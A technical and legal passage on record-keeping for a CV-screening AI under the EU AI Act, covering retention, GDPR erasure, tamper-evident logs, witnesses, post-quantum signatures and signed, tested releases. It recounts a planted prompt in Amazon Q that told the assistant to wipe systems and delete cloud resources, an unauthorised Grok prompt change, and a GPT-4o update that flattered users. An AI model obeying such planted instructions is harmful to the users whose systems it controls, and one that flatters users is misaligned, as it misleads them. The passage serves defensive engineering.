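Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the employer, to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's text shows no change to either rule in the 2026 amendment. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market.

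In a hosted service, the provider controls nearly all the logs. The employer controls the statuses in its own recruitment database and whatever it has exported. Article 26(6) does not oblige the employer to keep logs outside its control, but it will want a copy if it faces a complaint after cancelling its subscription. The contract should give the employer a right to export the logs, including for some months after the contract ends.

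Six months is a short time to keep recruitment records, because some member states allow discrimination claims well after that. An applicant may also need several rejections before suspecting a pattern. The words about intended purpose arguably require the provider of a CV screener to keep its records for longer than the minimum, perhaps until the usual period for claims has ended.

The provider should also keep each release manifest, the signed list of a release's components and versions, for at least as long as any log that refers to it. Without the manifest, an investigator may be unable to tell what was in release 2028.03.1, the release named in the sample record. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to file the manifests with the ten-year documentation.

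Storage costs hardly affect what to record or how long to keep it. A service that writes 50,000 records a day at 2 KB each produces 100 MB a day, about 18 GB in six months and 365 GB in ten years, which fits on a laptop. Solozobov's scheme lets an operator keep light records of most decisions and full records of a sample. The CV-screening provider would save almost nothing by sampling at this size, and an applicant who complained would probably have only a light record. Attaching a 200 KB CV to every record would raise the six-month total to about 1.8 TB. That is still affordable, but it would put thousands of career histories into a file designed so that nobody can remove anything undetected.

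### Erasing a person from a permanent record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need and to erase the data once the purpose has ended. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. An applicant who asks for erasure after two months will probably not get the log record deleted, because the GDPR makes exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. Once the minimum has passed, the employer and the provider need their own reason for keeping the record, and the possibility that it might be useful is not enough.

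Deletion is awkward in a tamper-evident log, since removing one applicant's record looks just like tampering. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addresses a similar difficulty in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a record that many parties hold copies of and can normally only add to. One company runs the provider's log and can delete old files, so the log is not a blockchain and the guidelines apply mostly by analogy. The analogy becomes close once outsiders hold copies of the records or hashes of them.

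The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, and it does not accept a blockchain's lifetime as a retention period in itself. It advises organisations to keep personal data off the chain and, if they must put something on it, to store only a proof that the data exist. For the CV screener, this means keeping the CV, name and e-mail address in an ordinary database from which the provider can delete them.

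Whether the remaining hash is still personal data depends partly on how the provider computed it. Anyone who suspects that a particular person applied can hash that person's e-mail address and search the log for the result. Even without a particular person in mind, someone can guess the original data if it has few possible values. A century has about 36,500 dates of birth, and a laptop can hash all of them in less than a second. A keyed hash prevents this because it mixes the data with a long random secret, and nobody can test a guess without that secret. The EDPB still treats a keyed hash as personal data. However, it accepts that once the organisation has deleted the key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the key never leaked and the method remains unbroken.

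The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashing personal data. One passage recommends a keyed hash as a form of proof, but a later one advises against putting personal data on a blockchain even in hashed form. They probably mean that it is better to store nothing derived from personal data on the blockchain, and that a keyed hash is the fallback for those who cannot avoid it.

Whether a hash is personal data may also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Under the draft, if the provider processes applications on the employer's behalf, the hashes are assessed from the employer's perspective for both, so they are personal data for both. The hashes may be anonymous for an independent outside party that stores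 them and has no realistic way of getting the keys. They would be personal data if that party was likely to pass them to somebody who could identify the applicants, and a contractual promise not to do so would not by itself rule this out.

The provider would be unwise to rely heavily on this relative test. The Commission proposed writing it into the GDPR, but the Council's compromise text of May 2026 deleted the proposal, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Giving the outside party a single hash that covers thousands of records is safer, because the party can learn practically nothing from it about any one applicant.

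Some personal data, such as the model's written justification, have to be in the log itself. The provider can make these data deletable by creating a random encryption key for each applicant, encrypting the personal fields with that key before writing the record, and keeping the keys in a separate store. When the retention period ends or a valid erasure request arrives, the provider destroys that applicant's key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the record's hash does not change and checks on the rest of the log still work, but nobody can read the text.

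This works only if the provider destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups, which is the step most likely to go wrong. The EDPB adds that encrypted personal data are still personal data, that a key may have leaked before it was destroyed, and that even the best encryption eventually becomes breakable if the record is kept indefinitely. Destroying keys is therefore a good way to remove one applicant's data early, but it does not replace deleting the whole file when its retention period ends.

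### Recruiters in the log

The log also records the time of every login, override and pause over a list by the recruiters. An employer could easily use it to rank its staff by speed. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability and found evidence that employees resist practices imposed on them for this purpose. They call the wider effect "accountability capture", in which an organisation rearranges work to produce records and people then adjust their behaviour to the records. The survey shows that the effect occurs but is too small to establish how common it is.

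For the CV screener, the adjustment could defeat the purpose of the log. A recruiter who knows that overrides attract attention may stop overriding, even when the ranking is plainly wrong. Human oversight would then get worse, although the log would show fewer overrides. The reason field has a similar weakness, because people under time pressure tend to type whatever the form will accept.

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. The duty concerns workers who "will be subject to the use of" the system, and it is unclear whether that includes recruiters who operate it. Employers should assume that it does, because the GDPR requires them to tell recruiters about the logging anyway. Article 2(11) allows member states to give workers stronger protection.

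Pseudonyms help only if someone other than the recruiter's manager holds the list linking them to names. Someone investigating a specific complaint can then ask who u-5f2c is, and the log should record that request too. The employer's weekly review of overrides can use the pseudonyms alone.

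## Making alteration of the log detectable

An employer can hash a finished file and compare the hash months later to check whether the file has changed. The CV screener's log keeps growing, and at 50,000 records a day, a hash of the whole file is out of date within about two seconds. The provider therefore needs a hash that it can update as records are added.

### A chain of hashes

The simplest fingerprint of this kind is a hash chain, in which the logging software hashes each new record together with the hash before it:

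`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)`

H is the hash formula, and the two bars mean that the record follows directly after the previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and on all earlier ones.

In a toy example, each record is an applicant's score. The chain starts from 0, and H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the score, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Somebody later lowers the second applicant's score from 71 to 51 to make her rejection look justified.

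| Record | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 71 | 69 | 51 | 49 |
| 3 | 64 | 75 | 64 | 69 |
| 4 | 49 | 23 | 49 | 60 |

If the editor changes only the score, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 49 where the log has 69. But the toy formula is too weak for real use, because the editor can hide the change from someone who knows only the final hash. The editor does this by also raising the third applicant's score from 64 to 70, which brings the third hash back to 75 and the last one back to 23. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a compensating change with SHA-256.

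Even with SHA-256, an intruder who can write to the whole file can edit the second record and recompute every later hash. For a million records, about three weeks of the CV screener's log, this takes a laptop a few seconds. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who wrote down the original final hash, 23, can tell that it has changed to 60.

Tests of such logs do not always include this attack. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records the actions of AI agents on a personal computer. In one test, Zhang changed the third of five records directly in the database, and the record's hash no longer matched the stored one. Zhang did not rebuild the other hashes to match, and says that PunkGo offers no defence against someone with full control of the machine who rebuilds them.

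### Signed checkpoints

The provider can make a rewritten chain detectable by regularly signing a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's size and latest hash. The example in *tlog cosignature*, a public specification, covers a log of 20,852,163 records in a few lines of text that give the log's name, the number of records, the hash and the signatures. An intruder who rewrites the chain cannot sign a matching checkpoint without the secret key. The provider should therefore keep the key off the server that writes the log, ideally in a separate device that signs checkpoints but never releases the key.

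Checkpoints protect only the records they cover. An intruder can still rewrite up to about 2,100 recent records if the provider signs a checkpoint every hour, or up to about 35 if it signs one every minute. Those records may well include the traces of the break-in.

### Keys that protect earlier records

In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, worked out how to detect changes to records written before a break-in. The software computes a tag for each record, a keyed hash that nobody can produce without the current secret key. It then derives the next key from the current one with a formula that nobody can feasibly reverse, and erases the current key. An intruder who takes over after record 500 finds key 501 and can compute all later keys but no earlier ones, and so can forge future records but cannot alter old ones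 undetected. An auditor who has kept the first key elsewhere can derive all the others and check every tag.

This property is called forward security. The tags are evidence only to people who trust the holder of the first key, because that person can forge the entire log. If the provider generated the key and kept a copy, the tags protect the provider against intruders but prove little to an authority that suspects the provider itself.

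An intruder might also truncate the log, deleting the most recent records without changing any others. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that resists this. Nitro merges the tags into one running tag using XOR, which adds binary numbers without carrying. If the tags of three records are 9, 4 and 7, the running tag goes from 9 to 13 to 10. To remove the third record unnoticed, an intruder must turn the 10 back into 13. That requires the third tag, 7, which the intruder can't recompute because the software has already erased the key that produced it.

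The protection fails if an intruder can obtain an old running tag. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted beside the records, so an intruder could delete the latest records and restore an old tag. Nitro saves a running tag only occasionally and encrypts it with a single-use value. The saved tags also help after an attack. The auditor can find the last one that still matches and treat the records up to that point as genuine, whereas with only one tag for the whole log, a single altered record would put every record in doubt.

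Forward security also depends on how quickly each tag is computed. Many logging programs queue events before processing them, and an intruder who gains control in the meantime can alter the queue. Nitro therefore computes each tag inside the core of the operating system as the event occurs. The CV-screening provider could likewise compute the tag at its gateway, before the record enters any queue.

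Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A busy server can make many thousands of these per second. In stress tests, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than other logging systems, and in more realistic tests 2 to 10 times better. It also lost almost no events, while the other systems lost between 31% and 98% under the same conditions. This matters more here than performance, because all the tags in a log can be valid even if it contains only 2% of what happened.

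The CV screener's log receives about one record every two seconds, far below such loads. But the provider also needs a log of the server the screener runs on, to find out who opened the prompt file and when, and that log could well lose events on a busy day.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single record. Suppose a rejected applicant's lawyer wants proof that the applicant's record is in a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) records. With the chain above, the provider would have to hand over every later record so that the lawyer could recompute the hashes. Those records could amount to about 2 GB of other people's applications.

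A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one top hash remains. Suppose four records have the hashes a, b, c and d. The software combines a and b into ab, combines c and d into cd, and combines ab and cd into the top hash, which goes into the checkpoint. To prove that the second record is in the log, the provider gives the lawyer the record and the hashes a and cd. The lawyer hashes the record to get b, combines a and b to get ab, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the signed top hash.

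This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs one extra hash for each level of the tree. A tree of 2^20 records has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. One of these is the hash of another applicant's record, but the keyed hashes and encrypted fields in that record protect its contents against guessing.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. For example, if the earlier checkpoint covered two records, its top hash was ab. The provider now supplies cd, and anyone who kept the old checkpoint can combine ab with cd and compare the result with the new top hash. If the provider had altered either of the first two records since then, it could not feasibly find a value for cd that combines with ab to give the new top hash. For a log of up to two million records, a consistency proof contains at most 22 hashes, or about 700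 bytes.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed such trees for tamper-evident logs in 2009, and according to Zhang, a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 KB. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose wrongly issued website certificates, uses the same kind of tree for billions of certificates. PunkGo adapts the tree to AI agents. For 10,000 records, its inclusion proofs contain 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, which matches the theory.

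PunkGo takes 19 milliseconds to produce such a proof because it loads all the stored hashes each time. Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 records for the same reason. The delay comes from PunkGo's implementation, not from Merkle trees. RuntimeGuard-AI, the prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree over 100,000 records, two days' worth for the CV screener, in 97 milliseconds. It checked an inclusion proof in 4 microseconds.

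Both programs add one marker to records and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them, since otherwise somebody could pass off a pair of hashes as a record. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, RuntimeGuard-AI pairs the last one with itself. A log of three records would therefore have the same top hash as a log of those three records with the last one repeated, so the checkpoint has to include the number of records.

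### When the operator holds both the log and the keys

None of this prevents the provider itself from altering the log. It can edit an old record, rebuild the tree and sign new checkpoints with the old dates. It can truncate the log by restoring a backup made before the records it wants to hide. It can also keep two logs, one for the employer and one for the authority, each with valid signatures and proofs, which cryptographers call a split view. The defence is to give the checkpoints to outside parties who compare them, soon after the provider signs them.

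A witness stores the size and top hash of the last checkpoint it countersigned. The provider submits each new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the stored size. The witness checks the provider's signature and the proof and, if both are valid, stores the new size and hash and countersigns. The companion specification *tlog witness* forbids a witness to countersign if the proof fails, but allows it to keep the failed request as possible evidence of misconduct. A provider that has cut its log from 1,048,576 records to 1,040,000 cannot prove that the shorter log extends the longer one.

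A countersignature means only that the witness who signed has seen no contradiction. A provider could still show different logs to different witnesses. People who rely on the log can prevent this by requiring countersignatures from several witnesses. If they require *k* signatures out of *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. If they require two signatures out of three, for example, at least one witness would have to sign both of two contradictory logs, which an honest witness refuses to do.

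To allow for *f* dishonest witnesses, 2*k* − *n* must be greater than *f*. If four of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers share at least three witnesses, so the arrangement tolerates two dishonest ones. But if any two of the five are offline, the provider cannot get a valid checkpoint.

The employer is an obvious witness for the CV screener, and the employer's software could check each checkpoint automatically. But if an applicant complains of discrimination, the employer and the provider may both benefit from a missing record. At least one witness should therefore have no stake in hiring decisions. This could be a works council, a specialist company, or another software provider that gets the same service in return. Witnesses see no applicant data, although a competitor acting as a witness would learn how many records the provider writes.

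Outside timestamping is easier to buy. A timestamping service receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a timestamp from a "qualified" service is legally presumed to show the correct time. A provider that edits its log in September cannot get a March timestamp for the new version. But the service signs any hash it receives without comparing it with earlier ones, so only a witness helps against a provider that has two versions timestamped in March and later produces the more convenient one.

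Restoring an altered record still takes a separate copy, such as a nightly one in the employer's own storage.

RuntimeGuard-AI adds a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt contains the record's hash and sequence number and shows whether the record had been written to disk. An employer that keeps its receipts can later demand the matching record and an inclusion proof. If the provider cannot produce them, the receipt is evidence that a record is missing. The CV-screening provider could also attach a receipt to each rejection e-mail, so that the applicant, who has the most to gain from the record, has evidence that it existed.

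### Events that never reached the log

Even with perfect proofs and honest witnesses, a log of this kind cannot prove that the software recorded every event or that a record was true when written. If an engineer bypasses the gateway and sends rejections by hand, the log has no record of them to hash. If a script releases a shortlist under a recruiter's name, the Merkle tree preserves the false name just as it would a true one.

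Zhang acknowledges this limit. In PunkGo, the agent itself carries out a command and then reports the result, and PunkGo checks the report's format but not whether it is true. The CV screener's gateway is less exposed to this problem because it runs the tools itself.

PunkGo also leaves no record when it refuses an action outside an agent's permissions. Zhang presents this as a deliberate trade-off and says an operator could add such records. A CV-screening provider should add them, because repeated refused tool calls are among the clearest signs that somebody is testing the system's limits.

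Sequence numbers are a simple partial remedy. If the software numbers every record, a deletion in the middle leaves a gap. On restart, RuntimeGuard-AI rejects any log whose numbers do not run from zero without a break, and if it fails to write a record, it stops instead of moving on to the next number. Events that never received a number leave no gap, so somebody has to compare the log with counts from elsewhere to find them. If 20 of 212 applicants got an interview and the mail server sent 192 rejections, but the log contains only 190 rejections, two are missing.

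The gateway can also wait to act until the disk confirms that it has stored the short first entry. Operating systems usually hold new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, so without this wait, a crash could erase the record of an e-mail that has already gone out.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measured how much waiting for the disk slows logging. With four parallel threads and records held in memory, RuntimeGuard-AI handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk on every request, it handled about 240 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. More threads did not help, because only one record at a time can take the next number. Nitro avoids this bottleneck by giving each processor core its own key and running tag, but its tags do not establish the order of events on different cores.

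For the CV screener the slowdown hardly matters. At 240 records a second, a day's 50,000 records take about three and a half minutes, and writing a second record for every event would double that to seven. The measurements come from a single Apple computer, and the prototype applied a simple text-matching rule where a real service would run a language model. Even so, a provider would notice the slowdown only if its disk were several hundred times slower. The confirmation covers only that one disk, so the provider still needs a copy elsewhere in case the machine burns or is stolen.

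The more serious drawback is that the service stops when logging stops. If the disk fills up overnight, the CV screener sends no messages until somebody fixes it, and applicants wait a few hours longer for an answer. A system that dispatches ambulances, which is also high-risk under Annex III, may have to act first and log the action afterwards.

Special hardware can protect the recording itself. HardLog, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, sends each event to an external device that cannot overwrite what it has stored. This slows the server considerably under heavy load, and companies that rent cloud servers usually cannot attach such a device.

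Some processors offer an alternative, a protected area where a program can run beyond the reach of the machine's administrators. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program running there. An outsider could use this statement to confirm that the program writing the log is the published version, which has no delete function. Zhang lists this as future work for PunkGo. It would stop administrators from secretly editing the log, provided the chip's manufacturer can be trusted, but it would not reveal events that never pass through the protected program.

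| | Nitro (2025) | PunkGo (February 2026) | RuntimeGuard-AI (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | System calls on a Linux server | Actions that an AI agent reports | Decisions of a rule that checks AI requests |
| Main protection | A new key after every record | Merkle tree | Signed receipts and signed Merkle trees |
| Measured speed | 10 to 25 times better than other systems under stress | About 400 actions a second | About 240 requests a second with disk confirmation |
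| Not protected against | Forged records after the intruder takes control | An administrator who rebuilds the tree | An operator who signs two histories or restores an old copy |

None of the three includes witnesses, so a provider that adopted one would have to arrange for witnesses itself. This is fairly easy with PunkGo, which already exports checkpoints in the standard format.

Providers should also ask for measurements before buying anything similar. The first RuntimeGuard-AI paper claimed that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, would provide accountability for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The released prototype did not reproduce the paper's performance figures, and the August study removed the proof component because that component had no connection to the decisions it was supposed to prove.

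### Signatures that weaken with age

A log from March 2028 may be needed as evidence in court in 2031, and its signature algorithm could be broken before then. If somebody learns to compute secret keys from public ones, they can forge the provider's signature on a checkpoint backdated to March 2028. The genuine signatures then lose their value as evidence, because nobody can tell them from forgeries.

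This risk became less theoretical in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased AI models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency and two other federal offices had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for faster upgrades.

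Those assessments are about the present, but a log needs signatures that will hold for years. The companies seem to see some urgency, as they have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should also withstand quantum computers.

Neither statement names the weakened algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from a list in the agency's technical advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Ed25519, which RuntimeGuard-AI uses to sign its receipts and checkpoints, relies on such a curve. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred other algorithms. Hurst's caution seems fair, since Valsorda is inferring from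 what the advice leaves out. Still, a provider building a log for December 2027 has no old records to convert and little reason to start with Ed25519 alone.

Post-quantum signatures are available now as an alternative. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, examined the results that Anthropic reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. *tlog checkpoint*, which defines the checkpoint format, and the specification for witnesses both recommend one of these, ML-DSA-44. Its signatures take up 2,420 bytes each, compared with 64 for Ed25519. This is negligible for one checkpoint a minute, but signing 50,000 receipts individually each day would add 121 MB, more than the records themselves. The provider may therefore prefer to sign records in batches and give each employer an inclusion proof.

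Post-quantum algorithms can fail as well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) accordingly treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm.

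The checkpoint format allows for such changes. A checkpoint can have several signatures, and software that reads it ignores those it does not recognise, so the provider can add a new signature beside the old one without breaking existing software. But the new signature adds no security as long as software still accepts the old one by itself, because an attacker would only need to forge the weaker of the two.

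A new algorithm protects only future checkpoints, so the provider also needs to renew the timestamps for those already in the archive. While the old algorithm is still sound, the provider sends each old checkpoint and its signatures to a timestamping service that uses a newer one. One timestamp covers all the records under a top hash. If the old algorithm later fails, the new timestamp shows that the signatures existed before anyone could forge them. A renewal made after the failure cannot show this, so a company whose existing logs rely on 256-bit elliptic curves would do well to renew the timestamps now, whether or not Valsorda turns out to be right.

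Hashes seem to be less at risk than signatures, and nothing in the December statements points to a problem with SHA-256. A witness that kept the March 2028 top hash in its own files could still confirm it in 2031, even if every signature from 2028 had become worthless. If SHA-256 began to weaken, the provider would have to hash all the records again with a stronger hash function and have the new top hash timestamped. A new timestamp on the old top hash would not be enough, because somebody might be able to construct different records that match it. The provider could include the records of applicants whose encryption keys it has destroyed, since the hash covers the encrypted text, but only if it has kept that text unchanged.

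## Authorising, signing, testing and reversing model updates

The release name in each log record, such as cv-screener 2028.03.1, helps an investigator only if the provider can show what that release contained, who approved it, and that the servers were running it.

### What belongs in a release

The screener's behaviour depends on its system prompt, tools, filters, cut-off, model version and retrieval data (the reference documents it adds to the prompt). It also depends on the language model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and on any adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes the model to a task.

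Signing the weights protects only one of these parts. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began repeating extremist posts by users of the social network X because of a faulty update that stayed active for 16 hours. According to a company statement reported by NDTV, the update changed code upstream of the chatbot and was "independent of the underlying language model". A signature on Grok's weights would therefore have remained valid throughout.

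The CV-screening provider could not sign the weights anyway, because the supplier keeps them. It can sign a release manifest that lists every part:

| Entry | Content for cv-screener 2028.03.1 |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 31; replaces 30 (2028.02.2) |
| Base model | Supplier's dated version of 4 November 2027; no hash available |
| Adapter | None |
| System prompt | prompt.txt, hash a41c… |
| Settings | Temperature 0, answer length, cut-off rule; settings file, hash 07be… |
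| Text extractor | Version 4.2.1, hash e95d… |
| Filters | Hidden-text filter and blocked phrases, hash 5c20… |
| Tools | set_status and send_email, with permitted arguments and message templates, hash b3f8… |
| Retrieval data | List of equivalent qualifications, copy of 28 February 2028, hash 1d67… |
| Program code | Gateway and web service, hash f20a…; build record 8812 |
| Approvals | Engineers e-017 and e-022, proposal 214 |
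| Signature | Release key, 3 March 2028 |

The entry for the base model is the weakest, because the provider has no file to hash and must rely on the supplier to state the version. The manifest deliberately omits job criteria, which belong in the log because recruiters change them every day. If each log record includes the manifest's hash as well as the release's name, nobody can later attach a different manifest to an old ranking.

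### From proposal to signed release

A change to any entry in the manifest should go through the same steps, even if it is one line in the prompt.

| Step | What it stops | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Changes hidden inside other changes | A running component matches no proposal |
| Approval by two people | One dishonest engineer, or one stolen password | The author appears among the approvers, or an approval is missing |
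| Build with recorded origin | Code added between approval and release | The build record names an unapproved source version |
| Signing | Files swapped after the build | The server refuses to load the release |
| Tests against the previous release | Harmful changes that the approvers overlooked | The same CVs get different scores |
| Limited rollout | Faults that appear only in real use | More overrides and complaints than under the old release |
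| Full release | Servers left on an old version | Log records from the same hour contain different manifest hashes |
| Rollback | Further harm from a bad release | Scores on the test CVs do not return to their old values |

The proposal describes the change, the reason for it and its expected effect on scores, so that the testers can check whether the actual effect matches. It should also address whether the change might require a new conformity assessment. Neither approver should be the proposal's author.

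A two-person approval rule is of little use if one person can bypass it. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed Grok's system prompt to make the chatbot give a set response on a political topic. Grok then brought up South African race relations in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that somebody had "circumvented" its existing review of prompt changes. It did not explain how, but promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

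xAI therefore had an approval procedure, but the live system evidently accepted a prompt that had not gone through it. The CV-screening provider can close this gap by having its servers load only files whose hashes are in a signed manifest, and by using a signing device that requires both approvals. An engineer acting alone could still write a new prompt file, but the service would not use it. The drawback is that an urgent fix at three in the morning also needs two people awake. One person should therefore be able to pause the e-mail tool or return to the previous release, since neither action introduces anything unapproved.

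xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. Two months later, after the July incident, the company blamed a prompt containing the words "You tell it like it is". The software developer Simon Willison searched the published history for the text and did not find it. Willison put this down to xAI's manual process for updating the public copy. A published prompt is evidence of what a company chose to publish, and only a check on the servers themselves can establish what they loaded.

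### Build records and the Amazon Q release

A build server turns source files into the finished program. A provenance record lists the version of the source the server used, the commands it ran, and the hash of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records, and its higher levels make the records harder to forge. in-toto is a common format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it, such as how it was built or which tests it passed. The developer ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, SLSA records and lists of components can all take this form. The provider can therefore check them with the same software.

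In July 2025, an intruder got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, through a build service. The assistant's source code was public, and anyone could propose a change. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, ran the build service, which processed these proposals automatically. Code in a proposal could read the service's memory and extract the token it used to log in to the source repository (AWS, 2025). The intruder extracted the token this way, and it allowed write access as well as read access.

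According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder then added malicious code that was "automatically included in a release", version 1.84.0. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the planted prompt, which instructed the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and replaced it with 1.85.0.

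Signing the release would not have helped, because AWS would have signed the intruder's code along with its own. A provenance record would have correctly shown that the official build server had used the official repository. It would have exposed the attack only if somebody had compared the recorded source version with a list of approved changes. Earlier controls had already failed, since the token had more rights than it needed and a change could reach customers without a second person approving it. The syntax error also suggests no test ran the added code.

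AWS now advises customers not to build proposals from strangers automatically, and to revoke non-essential write permissions. This advice is difficult to implement. A later bulletin from AWS (2026) dealt with a related weakness in the filters that determine whose proposals trigger a build. Researchers had demonstrated the weakness, and AWS checked its logs and found that nobody else had exploited it.

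### Signing tools and separate keys

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a signature format for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of files with their hashes and one signature over the whole list. The files can include weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. For the CV screener, the provider can put the supplier's version name and the temperature into a text file and sign it together with the prompt and filters.

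The format works with keys that a company manages itself and with Sigstore, an open-source signing service that ties a signature to an identity such as an e-mail account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model with one command and checks it with another. The second command takes the expected signer's identity, which matters because an intruder can produce a valid signature under their own name.

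Anyone who steals a provider's only signing key can release any update. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, limits the damage by dividing signing among four roles. The root keys, which several people keep offline, determine which other keys are valid. The targets key signs the hashes of the released files. The snapshot key signs a list of which signed documents belong together, so nobody can combine a new prompt with last year's filters. The timestamp key confirms at short intervals which snapshot is the latest. It has to stay online, where it is easiest to steal, but a thief who has only this key cannot sign a new prompt.

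Signed documents in this scheme have expiry dates. Without them, an intruder who controls the connection to a server could block all notice of updates and keep the server running a release with a known weakness. If the timestamp expires after a day, the server can raise an alarm when no new one has arrived by then.

Servers also reject any version number lower than one they have already accepted. An intruder therefore can't reinstall a validly signed release from 2027 whose filter misses white text. The same rule would stop the provider from rolling back from 2028.03.1 to 2028.02.2, so the provider publishes the old contents under a new number, 2028.03.2. It can have this fallback approved and signed before the rollout begins.

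The full framework suits software that runs on thousands of customers' computers. A provider with a dozen servers of its own may find four sets of keys excessive, but it can add expiry dates and increasing version numbers with almost no effort.

### Testing a release against the previous one

The tests score the same CVs with the new release and the old one. Suppose the provider keeps 400 pairs of test CVs, and the two CVs in each pair are identical except that one includes a year of parental leave. For each pair, the provider calculates how many points the leave lowers the score under each release, then takes the difference between the releases. If that difference has a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs, its average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 6/√400, or 0.3 points. A malicious line in the new release's prompt that lowers such applicants' scores by 2 points would stand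 out, because it would shift the average by more than six standard errors.

Tests like this find only the changes they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Nobody had tampered with the update, and it had passed its checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive results.

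The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The CV-screening provider should therefore test the complete release, even if it has already tested the new prompt and filter separately.

The provider should also be wary of user satisfaction as a measure. Recruiters may well prefer a screener that ranks candidates as they would, even when they are wrong. OpenAI later committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. For that to work, the provider has to decide before seeing the results who can block a release, because after weeks of work it is easy to find a reason to go ahead.

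### Limited rollout and rollback

A limited rollout exposes few people to faults that the tests missed. Consumer services usually pick a random sample of users, but a CV screener ranks applicants against one another, so everyone who applies for the same post needs the same release. The provider should therefore assign whole vacancies to the new release, perhaps one in twenty at first. Before the rollout, the provider can run the new release on live applications without using the scores. This affects no applicant but roughly doubles the model fees for a while.

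A small rollout is weak evidence about rare faults, so the provider needs to keep monitoring after the full release. If a fault never appears in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, if 1,000 applications produce no misdirected rejections, up to about three in every thousand could still produce one.

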